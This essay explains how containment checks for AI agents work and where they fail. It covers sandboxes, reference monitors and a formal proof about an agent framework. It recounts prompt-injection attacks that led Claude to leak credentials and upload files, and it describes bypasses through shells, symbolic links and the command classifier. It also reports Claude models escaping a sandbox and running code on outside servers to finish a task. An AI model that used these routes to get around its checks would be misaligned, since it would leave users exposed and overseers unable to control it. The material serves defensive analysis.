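# Do containment checks built for today's AI agents still hold for highly autonomous and self-improving ones?

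## What containment checks are, and which agents they were written for

A containment check is a rule that software outside an AI model uses to allow or block the model's attempted actions, such as deleting a file, contacting a server or issuing a refund. Training, by contrast, shapes what a model tends to attempt, but always leaves some chance that it will attempt something else. Developers wrote today's checks for agents that call a fixed set of tools inside a fixed program. Some newer agents keep working across many sessions, rewrite parts of their own software or start other agents, and AI systems already do some of the work of building their successors.

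### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can observe, act through tools and continue toward a goal. For example, when a coding agent has to repair a failing test, the software sends the model a description of the task and of three tools. One tool reads a file, one runs the tests, and one opens a change request, which is a proposed edit that a colleague can accept or reject.

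The model's first output is a tool call, a short structured text that names the file-reading tool and gives a path. Ordinary code parses the text, reads the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. In its second output, the model calls the test tool, and the code runs the test and returns the error message. In its third, the model calls the change-request tool with a corrected version of the file. The fourth output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

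The harness, which many authors call scaffolding, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, the tool definitions, the memory, the code that runs the loop and the rules for stopping it. In the example, the model itself produced only text. *Agent Safety is a Box*, a January 2026 post by Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, treats this as the starting point for safety, because running a model does nothing to the world until a tool acts on the output. A rule can therefore be applied before the text has any effect. The code that receives the path can reject any path outside the project folder, whatever led the model to produce it.

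### Three places to set a limit

The first place is the action interface, the fixed list of action types, with their arguments, through which a model's output can reach the framework. If the list has no action for sending email, the model cannot send email through it. Rules can also restrict the arguments. Brooker gives the example of a customer-service agent whose refund tool sits behind a gateway that rejects any refund of 500 or more. The gateway applies this limit even if the agent has received an injected instruction or its memory has been corrupted. The agent has no other way to reach the refund system, because its environment blocks network traffic to anywhere except the gateway.

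In the coding example, one approved call to the test tool runs whatever code the test files contain, and that code can open files and connections that never appear as tool calls. Developers therefore add a layer beneath the interface by confining the process that runs the code, usually in a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated group of processes that normally shares the host computer's operating-system kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. Engineers call either one a sandbox. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) describes these layers as a stack, with the action interface at the top and the sandbox, the host's kernel and the hardware below it. The paper recommends using the upper and lower layers together, since a sandbox can limit the damage from a bug that bypasses the interface.

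The third place is the network exit, where a proxy (a program that relays traffic) allows connections only to destinations on an approved list. This matters most for data theft, because a stolen file is of little use to an attacker until it leaves the machine.

### Current practice at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (April 2026 or later) shows how one AI company combines these limits, and is useful partly because it lists failures as well as designs. It distinguishes containment from supervision, in which someone judges the agent's actions one by one. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, began with supervision. It could read files freely but asked the user before each write, shell command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. Anthropic has since added a classifier, a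 model that approves the safer commands in the user's place, but it misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop.

Containment in Anthropic's products varies with the user. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container that uses gVisor, software that intercepts a program's requests to the operating system. The files last only as long as the session. Claude Code works on the user's machine, inside a sandbox that permits reading, restricts writing to the project workspace and denies network access by default. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge a shell command, and it uses a full virtual machine. Code inside the virtual machine can reach a settings folder and a folder the user has chosen, but the user's credentials stay outside.

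Cowork first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, where no component was authorized to grant an exception, but the product was unusable if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside, along with the file and network controls on that code. It considers the loss of security minimal. It also moved locally installed tool servers to the host, so the virtual machine no longer confines them, and now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

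In February 2026, during an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude Code with a routine-looking prompt that included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the legitimate user, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on outgoing traffic and on which files Claude could read would have helped.

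The other incident got past such a limit. Cowork's approved list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the workspace could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account on that same service. The proxy let the traffic through because the destination was on the list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. It concluded that approving an address permits every function available at that address.

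### The reference monitor

All of these limits apply an idea that Anderson set out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried that a user with legitimate access could write a hostile program, which a barrier around the machine would not stop. The panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to other programs, data or devices against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be drawn as a table, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The check does not depend on the program's purpose, so the idea transfers easily to an AI model whose aims nobody can inspect.

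Anderson set three requirements.

- The mechanism must always run. If the system suspends it for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standards.
- Nobody can be able to tamper with it, since a monitor that a user can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in every case, or that it always runs.

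One commercial system of the time, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed on these points. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. Teams hired to break into the system had succeeded several times.

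One group of Anthropic's failures fits Anderson's vocabulary, though the company does not use it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the clearest case, a downloaded project's settings file contained a command. The trust check existed and nobody had altered it, but Claude Code executed the command at startup, before the check ran.

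The upload through the approved service differs because the proxy ran, was intact, and applied its rule correctly. The files left because the rule was too broad. Anderson's requirements ensure that a system enforces its rules, but not that the rules are good.

Current practice meets the third requirement least directly. Moon and Varshney point out that operators audit production sandboxes in use but do not prove them correct. Anthropic trusts widely used virtual machines and system-call filters because they have survived years of attack, and reports that its own custom proxy broke. A good record under attack is evidence that a tool is secure, but only against the attackers it has faced so far.

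### Agents outside the original design

The test-repairing agent suits these checks well. Its tools are known before it starts, it cannot edit the code that handles its tool calls, it works alone, and it finishes within a session. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change during that session. Four kinds of newer system violate one or more of these conditions.

Long-running agents keep working for days or weeks, or wake on a schedule, and carry files and memory from one session to the next. They are already in use. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a growing share of context outlives a session, including the stored state of scheduled and long-running agents. Limiting each action may do little to limit the total effect of such an agent's actions. For example, Brooker's gateway rule caps the size of a single refund but not the total refunded over a month.

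Other agents edit their own harness. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at time *t* as a pair, *A*ₜ = (*θ*ₜ, *Σ*ₜ), where *θ*ₜ is the model's weights and *Σ*ₜ is the harness, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An agent can improve by generating experience that is used to train *θ*, or by editing *Σ* while the weights stay fixed. The paper includes safety constraints in the control logic, so an agent that can edit all of *Σ* can edit its own constraints. Designers of such agents have to separate what the agent may change freely from what it can affect only through a containment check, and keep the check itself in the second group. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey from July, lists Gödel Agent and Darwin Gödel Machine as research systems that rewrite their own code.

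An agent may also start other agents, which make their own tool calls. Chen and colleagues report that a recent Anthropic essay describes this kind of delegation as the current stage of development. The essay's scale ends with agents that design and train the next model by themselves. According to the essay, by May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, but people still chose which research problems to pursue. The essay is a company's account of its own work, and Chen and colleagues say they use it as a frame, not as evidence.

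### Bounded and open-ended self-improvement

An agent can edit its own harness without being on the way to unlimited improvement. Chen and colleagues distinguish two cases by the role of the evaluator, their term for anything that judges the quality of a candidate result, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human rater. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or machinery by which it improves, and nothing outside it stays fixed. A coding agent that rewrites its prompts until it passes more of a locked set of tests is an example of the bounded case. If the agent can also rewrite the tests, a rising score no longer shows that it has improved.

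They also cover who validates each change. A person may review every change, or an automatic signal may validate them while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its changes with no human review.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey study bounded self-refinement, mostly with an automatic signal and a human auditor. The survey is decent evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the frontier, because it covers only the work that leading AI companies choose to publish, not everything they do internally.

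### Two starting views

Do checks built for the test-repairing agent still hold for these other systems? Two established positions suggest opposite answers.

Moon and Varshney argue that limits written in ordinary code stay as strong as models improve. Any safety method that relies on the model's behaviour depends on assumptions about that behaviour, which they expect to become harder to verify as models grow more capable. A check at the action interface depends instead on the running program matching its specification, which they call "a property of deterministic code that does not weaken with model capability." They support this with a formal proof about what such a check lets through. Brooker reaches much the same position from engineering practice, arguing that the limits belong outside the agent because people value agents for finding solutions nobody planned.

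In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated confinement as at best a supplement to giving an AI acceptable aims. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists the methods he called capability control. They include "boxing", which minimises contact between the AI and the world, "stunting", which limits its abilities or information, and tripwires that shut it down if it crosses some line. Boxing involves a trade-off, because an AI has to interact with the world to be of any use. Small interactions are also hard to eliminate. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, studied an AI that only answers questions and found that even this posed "considerable challenges".

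Bostrom was writing about a superintelligence, but one can take the worry seriously without believing that today's agents are close to one. Anthropic observes that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It also mentions that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

That observation is consistent with Moon and Varshney's claim, which applies only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface. Under that condition, a model gains no extra permissions by becoming more capable. Bostrom's argument applies when the condition fails, as it does almost immediately for a boxed superintelligence, because anything the machine tells its keepers already affects the world. The disagreement is therefore more about the assumptions behind a check than the code that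 enforces it, and a change in the agent can break one of those assumptions while leaving the others intact.

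## Proving that an agent framework enforces its limits

A developer might test a file check on fifty paths and see it refuse the right ones, but a model looking for a way around the rule may find an untested path that gets through. A formal proof covers all the paths at once. Moon and Varshney give such a proof for an agent framework, the part of the harness that receives the model's output and carries out actions. They call the method containment verification, and to their knowledge nobody had verified an agent framework by deductive proof before. Because a proof requires explicit assumptions, their work also helps show what a containment check depends on.

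### The AI as a havoc oracle

A proof about a framework needs some description of the AI that drives it. Nobody can write down how a large language model will behave in every situation, so Moon and Varshney replace the model with a havoc oracle, which may emit any action of the allowed type at any step. In program verification, "havoc" is a command that gives a variable an arbitrary value. An oracle is a component whose outputs the proof uses without modeling how the component produces them.

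The allowed type specifies only the form of an action. Suppose one action type is a file read, which takes a path. Requests to read a failing test and to read the user's saved passwords both have this form. The oracle may emit either, and the framework must allow the first and stop the second.

The proof assigns no probabilities to these choices, so it covers a model that picks actions at random as well as one that has studied the framework's source code and planned an attack on it. The proof fails if a framework stays within its limits only because the model rarely requests a forbidden action.

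### States, events and the policy

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a transition system: a set of states, a set of possible starting states, and a rule for which steps can lead from one state to another. For a simple file-reading agent, the state contains three values that stay fixed during a run: the workspace folder, the list of allowed tools and the maximum number of steps. It also contains a running record of the paths the agent has read, the tools it has called and the number of steps it has taken.

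Each step has four parts:

- *s*, the state before the step
- *a*, the action that the oracle emits
- *e*, the boundary event that results, which is an external effect as the check represents it, such as one file read or one tool call
- *s*′, the state after the step

When the framework refuses an action, the model of the system still includes a step, with a placeholder event called a "stutter" to show that the step has no external effect.

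The policy, written Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), is either true or false of a given step. For the file-reading agent, a file read must have a path under the workspace folder, a tool call must name a tool on the allowed list, and a loop step may occur only while the step count is within the maximum.

Because Π takes the state as an input, a policy can depend on the past, as the rule about the step count does, but only on the parts of it that the state records. Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if someone can write it in this form, using only actions, their arguments, events and state. Truthfulness is not boundary-enforceable, because whether a message deceives its reader depends on what the message means, and a rule about message types and destinations cannot express that.

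### The refinement proof

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The specification is a short, abstract account of what the framework may do. The implementation model follows the framework's dispatch loop, the code that takes each action and decides what runs next. Moon and Varshney first prove that the specification satisfies its policy. They then prove that the implementation model does only what the specification allows, a relationship called refinement.

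The two descriptions contain different details, so the proof must define when a state in one matches a state in the other, and likewise for events. Here *s* and *e* are the implementation's states and events, *m* and *f* are the specification's, Π is the implementation's policy, and Π₀ is the specification's. Refinement requires three conditions.

- R1, matching starts: every starting state of the implementation matches some starting state of the specification.
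- R2, matching steps: suppose *s* matches *m*, and the implementation can respond to action *a* by producing event *e* and moving to *s*′. Then the specification can respond to the same action by producing a matching event *f* and moving to a state *m*′ that matches *s*′.
- R3, matching policies: if a step of the specification satisfies Π₀, every matching step of the implementation satisfies Π.

The soundness theorem states that if the specification always satisfies Π₀ and these three conditions hold, then every step of every run of the implementation satisfies Π, whatever actions the oracle emits.

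Its proof is by induction, which establishes a fact for the start of a run and then shows that each step preserves it. Let the oracle emit any sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, …, and let the implementation pass through states *s*₀, *s*₁, ….

1. By R1, the starting state *s*₀ matches some starting state *m*₀ of the specification.
2. Suppose that after *k* steps the implementation's state *s*ₖ matches a specification state *m*ₖ. The oracle emits its next action. By R2, the specification can respond to that same action and end in a state that matches *s*ₖ₊₁. The match therefore survives one more step, and by repetition it survives the whole run.
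3. The implementation's run now has a matching run of the specification, made with the same actions. Every step of that matching run satisfies Π₀, because a separate proof shows that the specification starts out safe and that no step can make it unsafe.
4. By R3, every step of the implementation's run satisfies Π.

The argument does not depend on how the oracle chose its actions or how many there were. The only hard part is proving R2, which must hold for every possible action. An agent could ask to read any of infinitely many paths, but the proof needs only two cases. If the path is under the workspace folder, the loop produces a read event that the specification also allows. Otherwise, the loop produces a stutter. Each further action type adds its own cases.

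R2 would fail if it had to hold for every state that someone could write down. For example, someone could write down a state in which an agent with a limit of 20 steps has already taken 25. No run reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out. Moon and Varshney do this with an invariant, a set of facts that are true at the start and that every step preserves. These facts include that the step count is within its limit and that the length of the recorded history agrees with the count. The proof then has to match steps only from states where the invariant holds.

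The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language in which programmers write the required properties next to the code. Dafny's verifier automatically checks the whole proof that the code meets those properties and rejects it if there is a gap.

### PocketFlow, with one permitted and one refused action

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, an open-source framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph. Each node does one job, such as reading a file, and emits a label when it finishes. The runtime then follows the arrow with that label to the next node. The much larger frameworks LangChain and LangGraph have a similar dispatch loop, so PocketFlow serves as a small stand-in for them. The verified interface has four action types, and the policy is the three rules on reads, tool calls and steps.

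Suppose the agent that repairs a failing test runs on this loop. Its workspace is `/work/shop`, its one allowed tool is `run_tests`, and it may take at most 20 steps. It has read nothing so far. The model outputs a request to read `/work/shop/test_cart.py`, which the framework turns into a read action. The path is inside the workspace, so the framework opens the file. The event *e* is a file read, the new state *s*′ has one path in its record, and Π holds for the step.

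The test file contains a planted instruction, and the model now outputs a request to read `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`, which holds the keys to the user's cloud account. This request is also a well-formed read action, so the havoc oracle may emit it. The path lies outside the workspace folder, so the framework does not open the file. The event is a stutter, and the record still has one path in it. Π also holds for this step, because a step with no external effect breaks none of the rules. A step whose event is a read of the credentials file would violate Π, and the theorem establishes that no run of the modelled loop contains such a step, however many times the model outputs the request.

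Even if the proof is correct, an agent may be able to read files outside its workspace, because the proof covers only the rule as written. In the Dafny version of the theorem, the file rule requires that each recorded path "StartsWith" the workspace folder. If that is a plain text comparison, the path `/work/shop/../../home/ana/.aws/credentials` passes, because it begins with the right folder and then uses `..` to climb out of it. Other code could resolve such paths before the comparison. But a symbolic link, which is an entry inside the workspace that points to a file elsewhere, would still satisfy any rule about the text of the path, and it could give the agent the same credentials.

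### From the proof to a running program

Dafny can translate verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. In the translated program, a small piece of connecting code called a shim replaces the oracle. Whenever the loop needs an action, the shim gets one from the component the developer has plugged in, which in practice is a language model. The developer can replace that model with a better one without changing the proof.

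Moon and Varshney ran the translated program on sequences that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. This ordinary test has some value because the proof assumes that the translation into Python is correct.

The translation is one part of the trusted base, the components that must be correct for the guarantee to hold and that the guarantee does not itself prove correct. The others are:

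- the policy
- the definitions of matching states and events
- the boundary that should catch every real effect
- the parser and shim that turn the model's raw output into typed actions
- Dafny's verifier

The trusted base does not include the AI model, its training or its prompts. The implementation model leaves out timing, hardware faults and concurrency (several processes running at once), so the proof does not cover attacks that use them. Moon and Varshney compare these omissions with those of seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel whose proof also excludes hardware faults.

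Kumar's (2019) slides, *Verification & Containment*, describe two ways a correct proof can fail to protect anyone. A specification gap is a difference between what people want and what the formal specification requires. The symbolic link is an example, because the rule about paths doesn't quite match what its author intended. A modelling gap is a difference between the formal model and the real system, which an error in the translation to Python would create.

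Modelling gaps can become very small. The most thorough proofs Kumar describes don't assume that compilers or operating systems are correct. They assume only the meaning of Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and that the circuit board behaves as specified. Moon and Varshney assume far more, but they could reduce their assumptions with more engineering. Specification gaps are harder to close with engineering, because someone has to decide what counts as harm and then express it in terms of events.

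### Results from two workflows

The experiments covered two PocketFlow workflows: the file-reading agent and a retrieval agent, which looks up documents and uses them to answer questions. Language models drafted the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them.

Moon and Varshney worried that a model that could see the framework's code would write a safety property that only described what the code already did. Every program satisfies a description of itself, so such a property would prove nothing. They therefore used four runs to compare hiding the code from the step that wrote the property, with an "information barrier", and letting that step read the code.

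Each specification had to pass three tests before the final check. In the first, Dafny had to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds. In the second, the pipeline removed most of the proof's invariant, and in the third, it inserted a plausible mistake. The verifier had to reject the damaged proof both times, because a specification that lets a broken proof pass is too weak to be useful.

Every path through both workflows passed the gates, and Dafny then completed every required proof. Checking took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25 to 56% more tokens because the property-writing step also took the code as input.

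The barrier made little difference for the file-reading agent. Without it, the specification included a few details from the code, such as an extra condition on the history and comments citing source lines, but it did not become an empty description. The barrier mattered much more for the retrieval agent.

These times suggest that it would be practical to repeat the check after every change to a small framework, but they are weak evidence about large ones. The number of proof cases grows with the width of the framework's interface. Moon and Varshney regard dozens of action types with more complex dispatch as the real engineering test, which they leave to future work.

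Amazon Web Services has used Dafny on a much larger system outside AI. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* describes how the company spent four years rebuilding the engine that authorises requests to its cloud, which runs a billion times per second. It deployed the new engine in 2024 without incident, and customers got three times the performance. This is good evidence that a verified check can work under heavy commercial use. However, the Amazon team had an older engine whose behaviour the new one had to reproduce, while the designer of an agent framework usually has no such reference for what the rules should be.

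### Silent abstention

For the retrieval agent, one of the successful proofs included a safety rule that applied to nothing.

The effect that matters in this workflow is opening a document. When the agent opens one, it adds the document's identifier to the list `docs_read`, and the document should be on the approved list, `allowed_docs`. But the drafting models had to write their specifications around a fixed template that had no fields for documents. It had `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`, and required every entry in `tool_calls` to appear in `allowed_tools`.

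With the barrier in place, the drafting model treated opening a document as a kind of tool call. The specification added each document to `tool_calls` and required it to be on the allowed list. The names were misleading, but the rule correctly restricted which documents could be opened.

Without the barrier, the model recognised from the code that opening a document was not a tool call in this workflow. It therefore wrote a specification in which `tool_calls` never changed. The rule still read:

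*for every x in* `tool_calls`*, x is in* `allowed_tools`

But `tool_calls` was now always empty, and a statement about every member of an empty list is automatically true. Dafny therefore accepted the rule, which would have been true even if the framework had let the agent open any document at all.

Moon and Varshney call this silent abstention. The three gates did not catch it because they test whether the invariant contributes to the proof, not whether each safety rule ever applies to an event. Moon and Varshney recommend also checking that every rule has something to apply to in at least one state the system can reach. This check would catch an empty list but not a rule that misses only some of the relevant events, as might happen if an agent could open documents in two ways and the specification recorded only one.

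Someone who saw only the verifier's verdict could not have told the useful specification from the empty one. To trust a verified framework, a buyer would need to read the policy and compare it with what the agent can actually do, which is easier when the interface is small.

### The case for far more capable AI

In the abstract of a seminar talk on Moon and Varshney's work, Moon writes that the proof applies whether the system is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". This is because the proof covers every action the model could choose, and when a developer swaps in a more capable model, only the choice of actions changes at the boundary.

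Moon and Varshney apply this to the dangers people most often associate with very capable AI, including copying a model's weights to an outside server, making irreversible financial transactions and tampering with the systems that monitor or train the model. They argue that each of these requires an action at the boundary. A framework can refuse that action, as the PocketFlow policy does with a read outside the workspace. It can also leave out the action type altogether, which avoids the risk of writing a faulty rule for it.

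Leaving out action types makes an agent less useful, so a developer has to decide which ones it needs. The strength of the guarantee depends on that decision, and including a single general-purpose action, such as a command shell, removes most of the guarantee. Moon and Varshney see an advantage in making the choice visible, because outsiders can read a list of action types and object to it, which they cannot do with the effects of training.

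Even if the theorem holds, a stronger model might be better at finding effects that the theorem's description of the system leaves out, or at persuading people with messages that the policy permits. Moon and Varshney partly answer this concern by pointing out that a mismatch between the specification and the running program leaves an audit trail, and that engineers can repair it no matter how capable the AI is. This works for mismatches that the engineers notice. A gap in the containment layer does not widen as models improve, but a stronger model is probably more likely to find it before the engineers do. The paper accepts that the proof is not a complete safety solution, and it recommends combining a sandbox with methods that work on the model's behaviour.

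Moon and Varshney also offer no experimental evidence about the more autonomous kinds of agent, since they tested no system that modifies itself or contains several agents. They deduce their claim about superintelligence from the theorem, so it is only as well supported as the theorem's assumptions. They state some of these openly, including the requirement that every effect pass through the interface. Others are built into the mathematics. For example, the workspace folder, the tool list and the step limit are all constants in the theorem.

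### Six assumptions behind the guarantee

For the guarantee to carry over to a new kind of agent, six things have to be true of that agent.

1. All effects pass through the interface. Moon and Varshney call this effect exclusivity. If the agent can reach a file or a network connection by another route, the theorem does not apply to what it does there.
2. The policy captures the harm, including harm that builds up over time. Π applies to one step at a time and can use only the history that the state records, so a series of permitted steps may add up to something nobody would have permitted.
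3. The rules and the code that enforces them stay fixed. The proof concerns one particular dispatch loop with one set of limits, and an agent that can change either is no longer running the system that Dafny checked.
4. The action types stay fixed. The havoc oracle may emit anything on a list that someone wrote before the proof began. A tool that arrives later with a new type of action has no case in R2.
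5. One boundary covers everything the agent starts. The theorem describes a single run of a single loop. Two agents that each have a limit of 20 steps can take 40 between them without breaking any rule.
6. The trusted base is sound. This includes the parser, the shim and Dafny itself, as well as the Python runtime, operating system and hardware on which the verified loop runs.

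## Effects the check does not see: general-purpose tools, lower layers and people

Effect exclusivity is the assumption that every external effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface. This assumption can fail even for ordinary agents. A developer may install a tool that can do almost anything. The operating system or virtual machine under the check may have a flaw. Or the agent may send a permitted message to a person, who then does something the agent could not.

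### What a shell does to a precise rule

A shell, such as `bash`, runs any command it receives as text, and a code interpreter does the same with programs in a language such as Python. Adding either one to the list of allowed tools in the file-reading policy that Moon and Varshney proved lets an agent bypass most of that policy.

The model first calls the file-reading action on `/home/ana/.aws/credentials`, and the framework refuses because the path is outside the workspace. The model then calls `bash` with a one-line command that prints the same file. The boundary event for this step is a call to a tool named `bash`. The policy holds because that name is on the list, the step count is within its limit, and the record of paths read has not changed. The proof is still correct, even though the model now has the keys to the user's cloud account.

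We could call this a failure of effect exclusivity, because a program opened the file without producing a read event. Or we could say that effect exclusivity holds, since the shell call passed through the interface, but that the policy for shell calls in effect allows anything to run. The outcome for the user is the same under either description.

A rule about the text of each command is only a partial fix. It can safely allow a few exact commands with fixed arguments, but then the tool is no longer a general-purpose shell. For arbitrary programs, a result from the 1950s called Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide in every case whether a program will do some particular thing, such as open a given file.

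Text filters tend to fail long before anyone reaches that limit. Snowflake's Cortex agent treated `cat`, a command that prints a file, as safe to run without human approval. The company PromptArmor reported that a hidden instruction in a code repository led the agent to run a `cat` command with a second command nested inside it, which downloaded and ran an attacker's script. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, writes about the case that he does not trust lists of approved command patterns and prefers to assume that a command can do anything the process running it is allowed to do.

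A command that looks harmless can also do harm because of the files around it. Willison describes an attack by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, on the classifier that approves commands in Claude Code. Claude unpacked an archive and then ran Python code that imported a standard module, which caused Python to load a malicious file from the archive. Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the problem and tried to stop the malicious program, but the classifier blocked its command to do so.

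Some tools let an agent do anything it could do with a shell. The test tool in the earlier example runs whatever code the test files contain, so an agent that can edit those files can run any program. Access to a code repository can have the same effect. Willison once asked Claude, running on Anthropic's servers, to try out some virtual-machine software. The environment could not run virtual machines, so Claude added a workflow to the repository that made GitHub's servers run the tests, then removed it afterwards. Willison was pleased, and nothing bad happened. But a developer who had relied on the first environment's limits would have found the agent's code running on a different company's machine.

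### An inventory of one agent's tools

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) gives a small count to help show how much of an agent's reach comes through its shell. Takashita asked the commercial coding agent he was using for the paper to list every tool its harness gave it in one session. The agent had 43 of the 143 tools at the start and could load the other 100 with a search. The agent then sorted the tools into ten broad kinds of effect based on their descriptions.

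The 43 starting tools already covered all ten kinds of effect. For each kind, Takashita then crossed out every tool that could produce it, except the shell, and asked whether the agent still could.

| Kind of effect | Tools listed for it | Still reachable through the shell? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a file in the sandbox | 6 | Yes |
| Start a process | 4 | Yes |
| Reach the network | 7 | Yes |
| Change the repository | 8 | Yes |
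| Read secrets from the environment | 1 | Yes |
| Change an external service | 40 | No |
| Publish to a public place | 10 | No |
| Reach a person | 11 | No |
| Start another agent | 6 | No |
| Act at a future time | 5 | No |

Five kinds of effect survived. The other five did not, because they need a credential, such as an account that can send messages, and the shell did not have one. If a developer later put a messaging password where the shell could read it, the agent could send messages again without any change to the tool list.

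Takashita also tried the reverse, removing only the shell. This eliminated just one of the ten kinds of effect, reading secrets from the environment, because another tool could produce each of the other nine.

This is thin evidence for any general figure, because it comes from one author's session with one product, and the agent classified its own tools. Takashita calls the result a reading and not an audit. The inventory also leaves out the harness's requests for permission before some calls. Another agent might keep three or eight kinds of effect through its shell. The mechanism is easier to trust than the number, since any program a shell starts has the shell's access to files and connections.

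### Forbidden names and reachable paths

A list of forbidden names has the same weakness in ordinary software. Takashita wrote a trading application with an AI component that was never supposed to place an order, change the balance of a practice account or alter the user's settings. His original test looked for forbidden words, such as `place_order`, in the source file where the AI component starts, and passed if it found none.

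The test's list of forbidden functions was out of date. It included `place_order`, which did not exist in the program, but omitted `_place` and `sell_qty`, the functions that placed and sold orders. The test also read only one file, so it could not detect a forbidden call made indirectly through another file.

Takashita replaced it with a check of every reachable path, which works in four steps.

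1. The developer writes a map. It names groups of dangerous functions, the entry points where untrusted input arrives (such as the chat window), and the groups that each entry point may reach.
2. The checker reads the program's source code and works out which functions can call which others.
3. Starting from each entry point, it follows every chain of calls. If a chain reaches a group that the map does not allow, the check fails.
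4. If the code sends data to a destination that the map doesn't mention, the check also fails. The developer cannot pass by leaving something out.

He then planted eight holes in a copy of the application. The word list caught two and the path check caught all eight. The six that the word list missed included a direct call to the real order function, the same call under a different name, and a call through a helper function that the chat code already used.

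Takashita designed both the checker and the holes, so catching all eight mostly shows that the checker does what he built it to do. His second trial is more informative. He ran the checker on a note-taking program, also his own, that exposed 38 functions to its user interface. It reported that three of them could reach something dangerous, but 11 could. The checker had missed one way of passing messages between parts of the program and one way of writing a module's name, because the trading application used neither. He fixed both problems in an afternoon, and the checker then also caught both holes he had planted in this program.

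A developer can use a check like this before an agent runs to test effect exclusivity, which a proof about the dispatch loop only assumes. The checker searches for paths outside the loop, but it can't search past a shell, because the next program in the chain does not exist until the model writes it. It can report only that the agent can reach a shell. The developer then has to remove the shell or put a limit in a layer below it.

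### Checks beneath the shell

Removing it is seldom realistic for a coding agent. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that such agents run arbitrary code by design, because they have to execute a program to see whether it works. The guidance therefore puts its mandatory limits in the operating system, including blocks on connections to arbitrary sites and on writes outside the workspace. It also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, which would have protected the credentials in the example above. The operating system would refuse to open the file whether the request came from the file-reading tool, `bash` or a program that `bash` had started.

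This effectively moves the checked interface down a layer. The boundary events become file openings and network connections, and a shell cannot affect a file or a server without one of them, as long as the operating system works correctly. So effect exclusivity can hold again, but for coarser events. For example, an operating system can detect that a program has connected to a payment service, but it normally cannot read the encrypted request to determine whether it is for a refund of 5 or of 5,000.

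CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from authorization, which controls what the agent may do once it gets there. When files were uploaded through Anthropic's own approved service, only the first had been addressed. Willison reports a similar case from ordinary web security. ChatGPT shows custom web pages inside a sandboxed frame, where scripts can load from only a handful of sites, including YouTube. The company Parameter Labs found that a YouTube function would return a script of the attacker's choosing. Combined with some other flaws, this gave access to users' private data. OpenAI has since fixed the problem.

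Keeping credentials out of the agent's code can restore some of the check's precision. Willison describes Deno Sandbox, a hosted service in which code sees a placeholder instead of a password or key. When the code sends a request to an approved site, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real key, so the code never holds the key and cannot steal it. The code can still misuse the key by sending bad requests to the approved site, so those requests need checking too. Brooker's refund gateway does this for one kind of request. If the agent's shell has no credentials and narrow gateways hold them instead, the agent can still program freely, but its outward effects are subject to rules that can specify amounts and recipients.

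### The software and hardware under the check

This arrangement relies on the operating system, the virtual machine and the hardware, which Moon and Varshney's proof assumes are trustworthy. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a 2026 test that found an ordinary virtual machine was not enough to contain a cyber-capable model.

A single test doesn't show how often this would happen in practice, but it does weaken Anthropic's argument for trusting widely used virtual machines because they have survived years of attack. Most of those attackers were human, and humans are expensive and get tired. The tester blamed the amount of code exposed to the agent. Anderson made a similar complaint in 1972 about an operating system too large to analyse, and the test suggests the same remedy of putting less software within the agent's reach.

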